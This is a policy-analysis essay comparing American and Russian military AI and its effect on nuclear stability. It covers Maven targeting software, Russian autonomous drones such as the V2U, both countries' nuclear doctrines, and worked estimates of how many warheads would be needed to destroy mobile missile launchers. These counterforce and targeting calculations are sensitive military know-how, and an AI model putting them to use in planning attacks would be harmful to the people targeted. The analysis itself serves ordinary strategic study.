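Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set American policy in a memorandum of 9 January 2026, the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* of the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department. He ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first" through seven "Pace-Setting Projects". The memorandum also requires offices to open their data to AI developers and sets an "AI Model Parity" rule, as Courtney describes in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*. The rule is meant to give soldiers new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. One of the seven projects, Agent Network, applies AI to battle management and targeting. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* lists the command responsible for Europe among the project's partners.

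The most important system already in use is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of a 2017 project to analyse drone video. The contractor Palantir now runs it as a general command tool. It combines satellite images, drone video, intelligence reports and logistics data on one screen, where users can pick out targets, compare ways of attacking them and follow the results. More than 100,000 people use it, according to a Pentagon official cited in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). In October 2026 the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands. The Pentagon has raised the ceiling on Palantir's contract to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, according to The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*, which cites the trade outlet DefenseScoop.

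Maven's biggest test so far was the war with Iran in 2026. Defense Department officials say they used it to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of Operation Epic Fury, or about one every three minutes (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). This official count does not separate out the targets analysts already had on file before the war, or measure how many the software got wrong. Munitions also remained a constraint on speed. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said the war had shown that the department needed a clearer view of its munitions stocks, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*.

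The Pentagon also buys directly from the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Its internal portal, GenAI.mil, offers models from OpenAI and xAI alongside Google's Gemini. Annett and Giordano, writing for the National Defense University, describe plans to put xAI's Grok on classified networks too. No Russian company could supply equivalent models, and Russia could not run them on that scale even if one did.

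A large planned increase in US spending is uncertain. The 2027 request contains $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office that develops drones and the software to coordinate them. That is about 240 times the $225.9 million it received the year before, and more than the $52.8 billion that The Cipher Brief gives as the request for the entire Marine Corps. But Breaking Defense (2026) notes that only $1 billion of it is in the Pentagon's base budget. The rest depends on Congress passing a separate spending bill. The office would also struggle to spend such a large increase well in one year.

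### What Russia has built

The Russian defence ministry has many AI organisations. Chatham House (2021) described a network of research bodies that developed under Sergei Shoigu, defence minister from 2012 to 2024. The ministry has an AI department, and the state electronics firm Roselektronika opened a laboratory in early 2022 to work on AI in military radio, as Starchak (2024) reported for Defense News. In February 2026 Putin created a presidential commission on AI that includes technology executives, the defence minister and the director of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service.

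In July 2022, Russia's defence ministry adopted a concept for developing and using weapons with AI. Russia made the concept public at the United Nations in March 2023, according to Bendett (2024) in *The Role of AI in Russia's Confrontation with the West*, a study for the Center for a New American Security. But the documents that would show Russia's real priorities remain classified. They include a 2014 programme for military robots and the State Armament Program, a ten-year procurement plan. In June 2025, Putin ordered that this plan be built around AI and other advanced technologies.

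Bendett warned of a wide gap between what Russia said about its weapons and what they could do. In 2024 he found it hard to tell whether the defence ministry had used AI in Ukraine at all. The evidence has improved since, mainly because Ukrainian engineers have taken apart many Russian drones.

The Kronshtadt company had promised since 2021 that one of its aircraft would command a swarm of ten smaller drones, but Bondar found no sign that it ever fielded such a system. Recovered wreckage of its Orion drones contained ordinary American components and no computer suited to advanced AI. By August 2025, industry observers thought the firm was heading for bankruptcy.

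The Molniya was less ambitious and has been far more successful. Volunteers working in garages designed it using foam and plywood, and the first version reportedly cost about $300. The operator picks a target on the video feed and locks on. If jamming then cuts the connection, a camera and a simple program keep the drone pointed at the target. The program tracks contrast and movement and cannot distinguish a tank from a tractor. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones in September 2025, against about 400 Lancets, which do a similar job and cost around $50,000 each.

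The V2U attack drone is the most autonomous of these weapons. Ukrainian examiners found that it carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin module on a Chinese circuit board, running YOLOv5, a free object-recognition program. Examples from June and July 2025 had modems, but those from October and November had no communication equipment, so nobody could have steered them. This is strong physical evidence that Russia has used a weapon that finds and selects its own targets.

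Bondar also thinks V2Us fly as a loose swarm and recognise each other by wing markings, though she says she inferred this from images. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly detected vehicles and civilians, left their planned route, circled and then attacked. She treats this as a group decision by the drones, but V2Us still carried modems a month or two later, so an operator may have been involved.

The manufacturer's claims about the Lancet are weaker evidence. ZALA Aero says its improved version can hit fast-moving targets, including Ukrainian sea drones, but Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of one such attack told Bondar's team that a person was probably flying the drone until the end.

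Much of what is publicly known about Russian command software comes from official statements. In June 2026 Defence Minister Andrei Belousov promised AI-assisted decisions in air defence by November (Teslova, 2026, *Russian defense minister says Moscow developing AI system*). He said that since April the ministry had also been building a shared picture of drone attacks, with every radar connected to it. Russian units are also due to receive a separate command program called Svod. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet, relays a warning from Forbes that Svod's usefulness will depend on good data and on communications that can withstand jamming. Nobody outside Russia has confirmed that any of these systems works as well as Maven, or even that it does the same kind of job.

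The organisational changes are easier to confirm. The ministry set up Rubicon, a drone unit that fights and trains others, in August 2024, and a separate branch called the Unmanned Systems Forces in 2025. Ukrainian soldiers quickly noticed the difference, because Rubicon's crews targeted their antennas, satellite terminals and supply routes as well as their drones. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service reports that Russia is creating unmanned units in all its services. According to Anadolu's Russian-language service, Belousov has claimed that the new forces use drones about three times as effectively as ordinary crews, but the figure is based on the ministry's own data.

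### Does fighting in Ukraine make up for the lag?

Russia's weakness in frontier AI may matter less than it seems. Bondar found that simple AI in thousands of cheap drones has done more for Russia than its elaborate projects. Having the world's best language model would not make the Molniya drone's guidance program any better at hitting a truck. Russia is also learning from the war. Belousov says the drone threat changes every two or three months, and an army that has to adapt that quickly learns things it could not learn from exercises.

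Some American officials seem to agree, at least about drones. The Turkish outlet Harici reports that the New York Times cited three sources in defence and intelligence agencies as saying that Russian and Chinese work on drones and autonomous systems had moved ahead of American efforts. This account is second-hand, and the claim about China drew on a military parade, where countries show what they want others to see. Officials who want Congress to approve $54.6 billion for autonomous weapons also have a reason to stress how far behind the United States is. Still, unlike the United States, Russia has fought a long war under heavy jamming against an opponent with thousands of cheap drones.

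Russia's wartime experience has limits. Ukraine learns from the same war and shares some of its lessons with its Western partners. Russian contract soldiers sometimes reach the front after only three weeks of training. Most importantly, the lessons concern a front line where targets are a few dozen kilometres away. They help very little with sorting satellite images of a whole continent or planning a campaign of 2,000 strikes in four days, tasks for which large models, big data centres and many satellites matter.

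These are also the abilities that a Russian nuclear planner would worry about. A V2U can threaten American nuclear forces only if somebody carries it to within about a hundred kilometres of them, as Ukraine did when it smuggled drones close to Russian bomber bases in 2025. Software like Maven is more relevant to counterforce because it shortens the time between seeing a target and attacking it. Success in Iran does not prove that it would work against Russia, which is about ten times larger and has much more practice hiding its mobile missiles. But Russia's progress in Ukraine gives it little protection if the United States gets better at counterforce.

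Bendett suggested in 2024 that the further behind Russia believes it is, the more risk it may accept in deploying AI. The V2U drone is some evidence for this. Removing the operator's link made it almost immune to jamming but left no one able to call off a mistaken attack. Bondar reports that Russia has kept developing and using it despite civilian casualties. But armed forces usually treat tactical drones very differently from nuclear command posts.

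| Element | Evidence | Bearing on nuclear forces |
|---|---|---|
| Large AI chips and data centres | Very large US lead. Russia's own target for 2030 is 1 exaflop; press reports describe a collapse in server smuggling | Limits how much sensor data Russia can analyse, both for finding targets and for reading warnings |
| Language models | Clear US lead. User ratings place the best Russian model 25th in its own language; the six-month estimate is an industry claim | Small direct effect; could matter for cyber operations and intelligence analysis |
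| People and money | Large US lead. Budget requests and Russian government targets, neither of which guarantees results | Pushes Russia towards cheap countermeasures |
| Targeting and command software | Probably a large US lead. Maven's wide use is well documented, but its record in Iran rests on officials' statements, as do most claims about Russian systems | The closest to counterforce, if sensors can find mobile launchers in the first place |
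| Small drones with onboard AI | No clear US lead, and Russia may be ahead. Bondar relies on recovered hardware, which is strong on autonomy and weak on swarming | Short range, so a threat mainly to bombers, radars and launchers that somebody can get close to |
| Chips for drones | Russia depends on foreign parts but still gets them. Recovered components and trade data agree on this | Sanctions are unlikely to stop Russia from building more autonomous weapons |

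## What do Russian and American officials and strategists say they fear?

In public, Russian officials seem to worry more about American missile defence, precision weapons and plans for space than about AI. American officials often talk about AI, but usually with China in mind. Each government still describes the other's military AI as a threat.

### Threats that depend on beliefs

*The Impact of AI on Strategic Stability* (Nadibaidze and Miotto, 2023) compares how the two governments talk about military AI. The American sources are official documents from 2014 to 2023, from the websites of the White House, the Defense Department and other agencies. The Russian sources are statements from 2017 to 2023, from government websites and keyword searches of the news agencies RIA Novosti, TASS and Interfax.

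Nadibaidze and Miotto work in the constructivist tradition of international relations, which holds that how threatening a weapon seems depends on who owns it as well as on what it can do. In a well-known example from 1995, the political scientist Alexander Wendt wrote that Americans find five North Korean nuclear weapons more threatening than five hundred British ones. Nadibaidze and Miotto argue that AI's effect on strategic stability also depends partly on what leaders believe about the technology and about the other side's intentions. They conclude that each government has come to treat its rival's AI as a threat, and that this feeds a cycle of misperceptions.

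*Disruptive Technologies as a Source of Strategic Destabilization* (Stefanovich, 2025) describes a similar cycle that began with missile defence. American work on missile shields led Russia to develop new ways of delivering nuclear weapons, which Vladimir Putin presented in 2018. The United States then cited those weapons to justify developing its own arsenal. Nadibaidze and Miotto thought that confidence-building measures, which make each side's intentions easier to read, could interrupt the cycle over AI, but they expected little progress after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

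Officials' statements may not reflect what they believe. Committees also draft American strategy papers over many months, while many of the Russian statements are remarks that a news agency reported, so the format may explain some of the difference in tone.

### The Russian debate

The most famous Russian statement on AI is Putin's claim, made to schoolchildren on the first day of term in September 2017, that whoever leads in the field "will become the ruler of the world". He added that nobody should have a monopoly on AI. RealClearWorld's *AI Risks to Conflict Escalation in US-Russia Confrontation* (2020) treats his forecast as exaggerated and too influential in the debate. In May 2020 Putin said that Russia could not secure the future of its civilisation without AI, hypersonic weapons and other new technologies.

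Putin sounds more confident about nuclear weapons. In June 2025 he claimed that 95% of Russia's strategic nuclear systems were modern, the highest share of any nuclear power (Petriv, *Putin Touts Russia’s Nuclear Arsenal as World’s Most Modern*).

Russian researchers have more specific worries. Karasev was concerned about the tracking of submarines and about fast, precise conventional missiles guided by AI. If these missiles could do jobs that once required nuclear weapons, a country under attack from them might have an incentive to use nuclear weapons first. He weighed these dangers against the benefit of better warning, and admitted that in 2020 nobody had serious evidence that the proposed systems would be effective.

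Karasev based his account of American intentions on public documents. The Pentagon's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review called for better attack assessment and "decision support technology" in nuclear command. The Pentagon's AI strategy of the same year called for AI to improve situational awareness and decision-making. Karasev concluded that the nuclear goals would require AI, although he noted that no nuclear doctrine yet included a plan to use it. A Russian planner could easily reach the same conclusion with less caution.

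Russian officers and diplomats tend to discuss different sides of the problem. Oleg Shakirov's annotated bibliography for the European Leadership Network, *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023), covers two groups of authors who only occasionally overlap. Those in military journals write about using AI for support work, early warning and nuclear command, while those in international relations journals write about strategic stability and arms control.

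The military authors mostly describe AI as a tool they want. Vasily Burenok, head of the defence ministry's 46th Central Research Institute, calls it one of the main directions of scientific and technological progress, in a passage quoted by Shakirov. Others complain that commanders face too much contradictory data and want automated systems to help them, though not necessarily to take over. One author describes a case in which radars and command posts detected a launch, but the crew made the final decision on whether it was valid.

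People who debate strategic stability tend to see AI as a danger. One concern in the Russian literature is that an enemy could use AI-enabled drones against nuclear forces or their command posts. Shakirov suggested that governments try "fear-mapping", in which they would list the disasters they imagine, analyze each one and work out how to prevent it. Russia might benefit from doing this at home first, since the officers who would use AI in its nuclear forces mostly aren't the people writing about AI's risks.

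American ambitions worry Stefanovich at least as much as any single technology. He thinks the Biden administration wanted to keep Western advantages in space, cyberspace and conventional hypersonic weapons while shrinking nuclear arsenals. That would have reduced the importance of the one field in which Russia is America's equal. He expected the Trump administration to go further and seek superiority. *Winning the Race*, the White House's AI plan of July 2025, bears him out, because it opens with Trump's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

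Stefanovich also finds American calls for human control of nuclear weapons "rather cynical". The general in charge of US nuclear forces has said that AI will improve nuclear command, and the US company Anduril has a contract to process data from military satellites, including those used for early warning. These plans don't contradict the American position as directly as Stefanovich suggests, since a country can use AI to process warning data and still leave the decision to launch to people, but Russia cannot check which tasks the Pentagon gives to AI and which it leaves to people.

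AI may still rank fairly low among the dangers Russian experts see. In December 2021, Savelyev and Alexandria asked twenty leading Russian specialists to name and rank the factors that would affect strategic stability up to 2036, for their paper *What Factors Affect Strategic Stability?* (2022). Most put space weapons among the main factors, according to Nadibaidze and Miotto. The paper's keywords also include missile defence, precision weapons and cyber weapons, but not AI. The sample was small, though, and the survey predates ChatGPT and the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

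### Ryabkov, Arbatov and the missing dialogue

At the Primakov Readings, a conference in Moscow, on 25 June 2024, a questioner asked Sergei Ryabkov, the Russian deputy foreign minister in charge of arms control, whether Russia could ensure its nuclear security in an era of AI competition. Ryabkov said it could, because recent work on nuclear deterrence would keep Russia secure "for decades to come", according to Reuters' *Russia has nuclear advances for an AI era*. The questioner had raised AI, but Ryabkov's quoted answer was about nuclear weapons. He also warned that the West might make a mistake by underestimating Russia's resolve. Anadolu Agency's *Russia asserts it has resources to signal nuclear deterrence to the West* (2024) quotes him as saying that Russia could get its signals through even if the other side refused a "clear and sober dialogue".

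Alexei Arbatov, a prominent Russian arms control expert, was less reassuring at the same event, suggesting that the world could slide into nuclear chaos without US–Russian talks on strategic stability. Antonov reports for Reuters that Arbatov wanted the talks to resume after the war in Ukraine, with the two countries preserving New START, negotiating a successor and later bringing in China, Britain and France. Ryabkov agreed that preventing nuclear chaos was a common task, but New START has since expired without a successor.

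Ryabkov has since sounded gloomier. In December 2025 he told the Valdai Discussion Club, a forum close to the Russian government, that the West had pushed strategic stability close to "the edge of an abyss", as TASS (2025) reported. He blamed the Biden administration's pursuit of a "strategic defeat" for Russia, not any technology. He also said the Trump administration had taken some steps in the right direction, according to TASS's *Relations with US, nuclear arms, Russia's security*.

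### What Russia's nuclear doctrine covers

Putin approved a new nuclear doctrine on 19 November 2024. The Russian Foreign Ministry's English text, *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), lists ten kinds of military risk that nuclear deterrence should neutralise. The technologies listed include missile defences, precision conventional weapons, hypersonic weapons, unmanned combat vehicles, directed-energy weapons such as lasers, anti-satellite weapons and strike systems in space. AI is not listed, although it could make several of these technologies more effective.

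Under the doctrine, Russia may use nuclear weapons if an enemy attacks it or its allies with weapons of mass destruction, or if a conventional attack creates a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. Three other conditions are closer to the question of whether an enemy could disarm Russia:

- Russia receives reliable data that ballistic missiles are attacking it or its allies.
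- An enemy acts against state or military infrastructure whose loss would disrupt Russia's nuclear response.
- Russia receives reliable data that aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or hypersonic weapons have taken off in a massive attack and crossed its border.

The missile condition allows launch on warning. Arbatov gives the timetable in the Russian International Affairs Council's *Nuclear Doctrine and Strategic Stability*. Satellites detect a launch within a minute and a half, and ground radars confirm the attack after 10 to 15 minutes. A Minuteman III takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and a submarine's Trident II about 20. After confirmation, Russian leaders would therefore have 15 to 20 minutes before a Minuteman III arrived but only 5 to 10 before a Trident II did, and they would need part of that time to pass on the order. AI could speed up the analysis, but radars still could not detect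 a missile until it rose above their horizon.

Arbatov thinks the infrastructure condition refers to cyber or electronic attacks on the command system, because other clauses already cover nuclear and conventional ones. As worded, the condition would not cover using AI to track a Russian missile launcher, since tracking a launcher does not disable it, but it might cover corrupting the data in an early-warning system. The doctrine does not specify how much damage would be enough. This seems deliberate, because one of Russia's stated principles is to keep an enemy uncertain about the scale, time and place of nuclear use.

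The condition about massive air attacks is new. Arbatov asks what counts as "massive" when Ukraine sometimes sends more than a hundred drones at once. He also asks how Russia would get reliable data on such an attack, since its early-warning satellites and radars detect ballistic missiles but not drones or cruise missiles.

Russia's 2020 doctrine allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack only if the attack threatened "the very existence of the state", according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*. Arbatov accepts that the new wording might lower the threshold somewhat, but he considers it more a clarification than an overhaul and sees no endorsement of a first strike in it.

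### What worries Washington

American interest in military AI grew partly out of a fear of decline. In 2014 Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel warned that the United States could no longer take for granted its dominance at sea, in the air and in space. He launched what became the Third Offset Strategy, a plan to counter Russian and Chinese military gains with better technology. Karasev notes that its priorities included autonomous learning systems and joint decision-making by people and machines. The Pentagon said in its 2018 AI strategy that both rivals were investing heavily in military AI and that the United States had to seize the initiative.

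Some American officials worry that Russia will give machines too much control over its nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France have promised to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, urged Russia and China to do the same. China agreed to a similar statement with the United States that November, but Russia did not join. Russia's doctrine reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president, but it leaves open how far machines may inform him or help carry out his order.

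According to Russia Matters' *AI and Nuclear Command, Control and Communications*, a European Leadership Network project found that the five officially recognised nuclear powers might put unproven systems into nuclear command for fear of lagging behind competitors' AI. The project's report, *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024), recommended a moratorium on the riskiest AI models. The finding applies to the United States as well as Russia because American officials fear losing their lead.

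Russia's more unusual nuclear weapons also alarm Washington. Poseidon is a nuclear-powered underwater drone that could carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. In 2018 the Pentagon singled it out as an "autonomous torpedo". Burevestnik is a nuclear-powered cruise missile with almost unlimited range. In December 2025 Ryabkov said that both had passed their trials and called them a strong signal of Russia's resolve, according to TASS's *Russia’s advanced weapons show its resolve to protect itself*.

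In February 2024 the White House confirmed that Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon, which American officials later described as a nuclear device for use in orbit. Putin denied planning to put nuclear weapons in space. Such a weapon could appeal to a country that is behind in AI, because an explosion in orbit could disable many of the satellites that supply American software with data. The explosion would also damage Russian and Chinese satellites.

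American officials have long feared that Russia might use a few nuclear weapons to escape defeat in a conventional war. In its 2018 nuclear review, the Pentagon argued that Russian leaders believed limited nuclear use could make an opponent back down, an idea American analysts call "escalate to de-escalate". Those who hold this view can point to Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine, which lists ending a war "on terms acceptable" to Russia as one aim of nuclear policy. Arbatov cites the same passage as evidence against a Russian policy of gradual nuclear escalation, because it also includes the aim of preventing hostilities from escalating.

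In June 2024 the analyst Ian Bremmer thought that Joe Biden might have concluded that Putin's nuclear threats over Ukraine were "not credible", according to Russia Matters' *Russia Analytical Report, June 3-10, 2024* (2024). Bremmer still saw a growing risk of conflict between Russia and the West. In 2023 members of the House Armed Services Committee called Biden's extension of New START "naive" and said Russia "cannot be trusted", according to the Federation of American Scientists. Vargulis (2025) finds a similar concern about Russia's conduct in American National Security Strategies, which link the Russian threat to violations of international law as well as to military power.

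On AI, American officials and strategists mainly fear China, which adopted a strategy in 2017 to lead the field by 2030. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, set up by Congress, warned that China could overtake the United States within a decade. This fear makes it harder for Russia to slow the competition, because the United States would keep building military AI even if Russia stopped. Much of the software it builds for a war with China could also help it fight Russia.

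### Fear, bargaining or propaganda?

Officials may talk about a danger because they fear it, want concessions, or hope to frighten foreign voters or win funding at home. A statement is good evidence of fear only if an official who wasn't afraid would have been much less likely to make it.

In an example with invented numbers, an observer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that Russia seriously fears American AI. Russia would complain about American AI with probability 0.9 if it were afraid and 0.8 if it only wanted concessions, so hearing a complaint raises the observer's estimate only to 53% (0.45/0.85). If the observer instead saw Russia spend heavily on hiding its missiles from AI, the estimate would rise to 80%, because a frightened government might do that with probability 0.4 and an unafraid one with probability 0.1.

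The 2024 doctrine is mixed evidence by this standard. *Putin Previews Changes To Nuclear Policy* (Liang and Mutalov, 2024) reports that the changes came from a yearlong analysis by officials from several ministries, which suggests that they were more than propaganda. But Putin announced them in advance. One new clause treats an attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack, and the Belfer Center thinks he proposed it to dissuade the West from helping Ukraine. *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine*, from the Polish research institute PISM, also describes an attempt to intimidate NATO, but adds that the doctrine reflects the weakening of Russia's conventional forces. Because those forces are weaker, the Russian government has reasons both to be afraid and to bluff.

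The timing of Russian statements also suggests bargaining. Two days after Ryabkov said Russia would be secure for decades, an interview appeared in which he urged the United States to heed Moscow's debate about changing its doctrine, according to Reuters' *Senior Russian diplomat says US must take heed of discussions* (2024). Putin had said a week earlier that Russia did not need a pre-emptive strike "yet". One of his reasons for reviewing the doctrine was Western work on low-yield nuclear warheads, according to Russia Matters' *Russia in Review, June 14-21, 2024* (2024).

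Ukraine's strikes on early-warning radars at Armavir and Orsk on 23 and 26 May 2024 unintentionally tested Russia's fear of being blinded. Russian doctrine at the time already allowed nuclear use after attacks that would undermine the country's nuclear response. Yet Moscow stayed silent until 3 June, according to SCEEUS's *The Ladder of Nuclear Escalation*. A terrified government would probably have protested sooner, although Moscow may have kept quiet to avoid having to act on its threat. By 29 May an American official had told the *Washington Post* that the United States was concerned about the strikes. Saying so meant criticising a partner and making Russia's threats look more effective, so the concern was probably sincere.

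Russia's spending is another clue to what it fears, because a government short of money is likely to spend it on what worries it most. Ryabkov said in October 2025 that Russia would not let itself be drawn into a "very costly arms race", according to TASS's *Russia will not allow itself to be drawn into costly arms race* (2025). CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* describes a Russian effort in 2025 to collect data for military AI, which focused on drone operations and the results of strikes. That focus fits a government more worried about losing on the battlefield in Ukraine than about AI helping to disarm it, but Russia would probably keep any AI work on its nuclear forces secret.

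The best evidence of what officials fear usually comes from secret documents, which often become available too late to help. In November 1983 a NATO exercise called Able Archer, which rehearsed the procedures for using nuclear weapons, alarmed Moscow. American intelligence analysts judged the next year that Soviet leaders had not really feared an attack. In 1990 a secret review for the president concluded that the fear had probably been genuine. Historians still disagree about how strong it was.

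Some signs that Russia feared AI could find its missiles would be visible sooner. It would probably send more mobile launchers on patrol in peacetime, keep more submarines at sea and build decoys to fool image-recognition software. It might also privately offer a valuable concession in return for limits on tracking. So far Moscow has tied talks on strategic stability to broader demands. Arbatov writes that it rejected American proposals to resume them, insisting that Washington first drop its "hostile policy" towards Russia. This suggests that Russia either used the talks as leverage over Ukraine or did not fear enough for its nuclear forces to put the talks ahead of its other demands.

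## Could AI find Russia's mobile missiles and submarines?

AI is making mobile missiles and submarines easier to find, but no public evidence suggests that the United States could find nearly all of Russia's at once. Silos are easier targets because they never move. Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, estimates that better guidance has raised the chance of two Minuteman III warheads destroying a Russian silo from 79% in 1985 to about 96% now. As silos become less safe, Russia has to rely more on mobile missiles, submarines and launching on warning.

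### From detection to strike

To destroy a mobile launcher, an attacker has to detect it, identify it, track it, pass its location to a weapon, strike it and confirm the result. AI helps most with the steps that consist of analysing data.

| Step | What AI can speed up | What else limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Sorting images, radar returns and radio signals | Whether a sensor covers the right place at the right time |
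| Identify | Telling launchers from other heavy vehicles | Image quality, and how good the decoys are |
| Track | Linking sightings from different sensors and predicting routes | Gaps between satellite passes, and air defences that keep drones out |
| Pass on the location | Choosing a weapon and preparing its aim point | Communication links, and the time leaders take to authorise an attack |
| Strike | Steering a weapon that can receive updates in flight | Flight time |
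| Confirm | Comparing images from before and after | Smoke, dust, and whether the sensors still work after nuclear explosions |

AI could help analysts identify missile launchers, but even a low error rate would produce many false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that satellites photograph 500,000 large vehicles across Russia in a day, and 200 of them are missile launchers. A program that recognises 99% of launchers and wrongly flags one in a thousand other vehicles would pick out 198 launchers and about 500 ordinary lorries. Cutting 500,000 candidates to about 700 would greatly reduce the analysts' work, but about seven in ten of those candidates would be wrong, so another sensor would have to check each one before the launchers moved.

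Bracken (2020), in *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, doubts that any one sensor will solve the problem. He expects progress to come from many brief contacts with the target, or "touchpoints", through drone video, satellite passes, phone tracking, hacked computers and informers. AI would direct the sensors and combine what they collect. If three sensors each miss a launcher 30% of the time and their misses are independent, all three miss it only 2.7% of the time (0.3³). But sensors often miss for the same reason. A tunnel, for example, hides a launcher from both cameras and radars.

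*The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) makes the best-known recent case that nuclear forces are becoming easier to destroy. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), its scheme for tracking launchers uses satellites that pass over the roads every 24 minutes and long-range drones that help fill the gaps. A launcher moving at 40 km/h covers 16 km between passes, so the tracking depends heavily on the drones. Lieber and Press applied the scheme to North Korea, where drones can see much of the country from outside its airspace. Russia is about 140 times larger, and most of its interior is far beyond the view of any drone outside its borders.

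### How far can a launcher get?

If a satellite spots a launcher just as an American ICBM leaves its silo, the launcher has 30 minutes to move before the missile arrives. At 40 km/h it could be anywhere within 20 km by then, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres (π × 20²). Assuming one warhead wrecks any launcher within 4 km, the attacker needs at least 25 warheads to cover that area, and more in practice because the blast areas have to overlap. Attacking all of Russia's roughly 198 mobile launchers this way would take almost 5,000 warheads, more than three times as many as the United States has on its deployed missiles.

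Roads and terrain can reduce that number a lot. If the launcher cannot leave a single road with no turnings, the attacker has to cover only 40 km of road. Each warhead covers 8 km, so 198 launchers would take five warheads each, or 990 in total, which the United States does have. Real roads have junctions and forest tracks, but a vehicle weighing more than 100 tons cannot use all of them. Long before a war, AI could work out from years of images which roads and clearings the launchers can use.

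The area grows with the square of the time that passes before the warhead arrives. A submarine close to the coast might deliver a warhead in 15 minutes, which cuts the radius to 10 km and the area to a quarter. A 12-minute delay before an ICBM's launch would nearly double the area, to about 2,460 square kilometres. The 12-minute figure comes from *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015), which cites a 1988 analysis of how quickly the US Air Force could give ten Minuteman missiles new targets. The Air Force has since upgraded its system, and AI could shorten the delay further, but not the missile's flight time.

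Even perfect live tracking of a target would not help a ballistic missile already in flight. Press explains that American nuclear weapons generally do not depend on outside signals for guidance, because war might cut off the signals and an enemy might corrupt them. Conventional cruise missiles and drones can accept updates in flight, but most would need hours to reach launchers deep inside Russia. A stealth bomber already overhead could attack within minutes of a sighting, if it survived Russian air defences long enough.

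These calculations assume that the launcher is moving. But crews on patrol also spend long periods parked under cover, and an attacker who knew exactly where a launcher was parked could destroy it with one warhead. A crew can drive away if it suspects that somebody has seen the launcher, but it may not know when that has happened.

### How many would survive?

Suppose 100 launchers are on patrol, and an attack has a 95% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average five survive, and the chance of destroying all 100 is about 0.6% (0.95¹⁰⁰). If the attack has a 99% chance against each launcher, one survives on average, and the chance of destroying all 100 is about 37%. A 90% chance of destroying all 100 would require a success rate of about 99.9% against each.

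Even 95% is hard to achieve, because every step up to and including the strike has to work. If each of those five steps succeeds 99% of the time, the whole sequence succeeds about 95% of the time (0.99⁵). At 90% per step, that falls to about 59%, and 41 of every 100 launchers survive. Confirming the result lets the attacker fire again at the launchers it missed, but by then they may have launched their missiles.

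The number of launchers on patrol matters more than the total Russia owns, since those in known garrisons are about as easy to target as silos. If only 30 are on patrol, an attack with a 95% chance of destroying each one has a 21% chance of destroying them all. If 150 are on patrol, the attacker needs a 99% chance against each one to have about the same chance of destroying them all. If better tracking cut the attacker's failure rate to a fifth, Russia could therefore offset it by sending out five times as many launchers.

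Dispersing missiles in a crisis is risky, however. Bracken writes that no country has ever sent out all its mobile missiles, and he fears that doing so could provoke the attack it was meant to guard against. Regular peacetime patrols would avoid some of that danger but require more fuel, maintenance and crew time.

The survivor calculation also assumes that each launcher's chance of survival is independent of the others', but launchers share radios, codes, training and vehicle designs. Suppose the attacker has broken the code that crews use to report their positions, and there is a 95% chance that Russia is still using it. The attack destroys all 100 launchers if the code is still in use and none if Russia has changed it. Each launcher still has a 5% chance of surviving, and the average number of survivors is still five, but the chance that none survives rises from 0.6% to 95%.

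A shared weakness can also ruin the attack. In the same example, there is a 5% chance that all 100 launchers survive and can fire back. AI makes such all-or-nothing results more likely if the attacker relies on one model to analyse every image, because a camouflage net that hides a launcher from the model in one forest will probably work in the next. The attacker might learn of the error only after missiles it thought it had destroyed had been launched. Press thinks missile defences could "mop up" a few survivors, but *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (2026) points out that interceptors which have to hit a warhead directly are vulnerable to countermeasures.

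### The Cold War hunt for mobile missiles

American intelligence agencies started hunting Soviet mobile missiles long before modern AI. In July 1985, the year the Soviet Union deployed its road-mobile SS-25, President Ronald Reagan ordered an urgent programme to attack mobile missiles. Long and Green found in a declassified history that the goal was to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75% of the Soviet mobile force.

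Radio signals were one way to find the missiles. A launcher travelled with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker, a security vehicle and a lorry with a field kitchen, and their crews sometimes had to talk by radio. Satellites could place a transmitter only to within several kilometres. Decoded messages could be more useful, because once analysts had worked out which clearing a code name referred to, they could find a launcher from its crew's own report. The Pentagon also spent heavily on a stealth drone to follow launchers from above, but the Cold War ended before the drone was ready and the programme was cancelled.

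Long and Green conclude that second-strike forces have been much more vulnerable than most analysts believed. Their evidence on mobile missiles is suggestive at best. Censors blacked out two pages on the subject in the National Security Agency's history, and some of the claimed successes rest on press reports. In *Article Review 41*, Ross (2015) admires the research but expects critics to object to its frequent use of words such as "likely", "suggestive" and "could". The official goal also fell far short of disarming the Soviet Union. If an attack destroyed 75% of Russia's mobile launchers today, about 50 would survive. Long and Green take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked.

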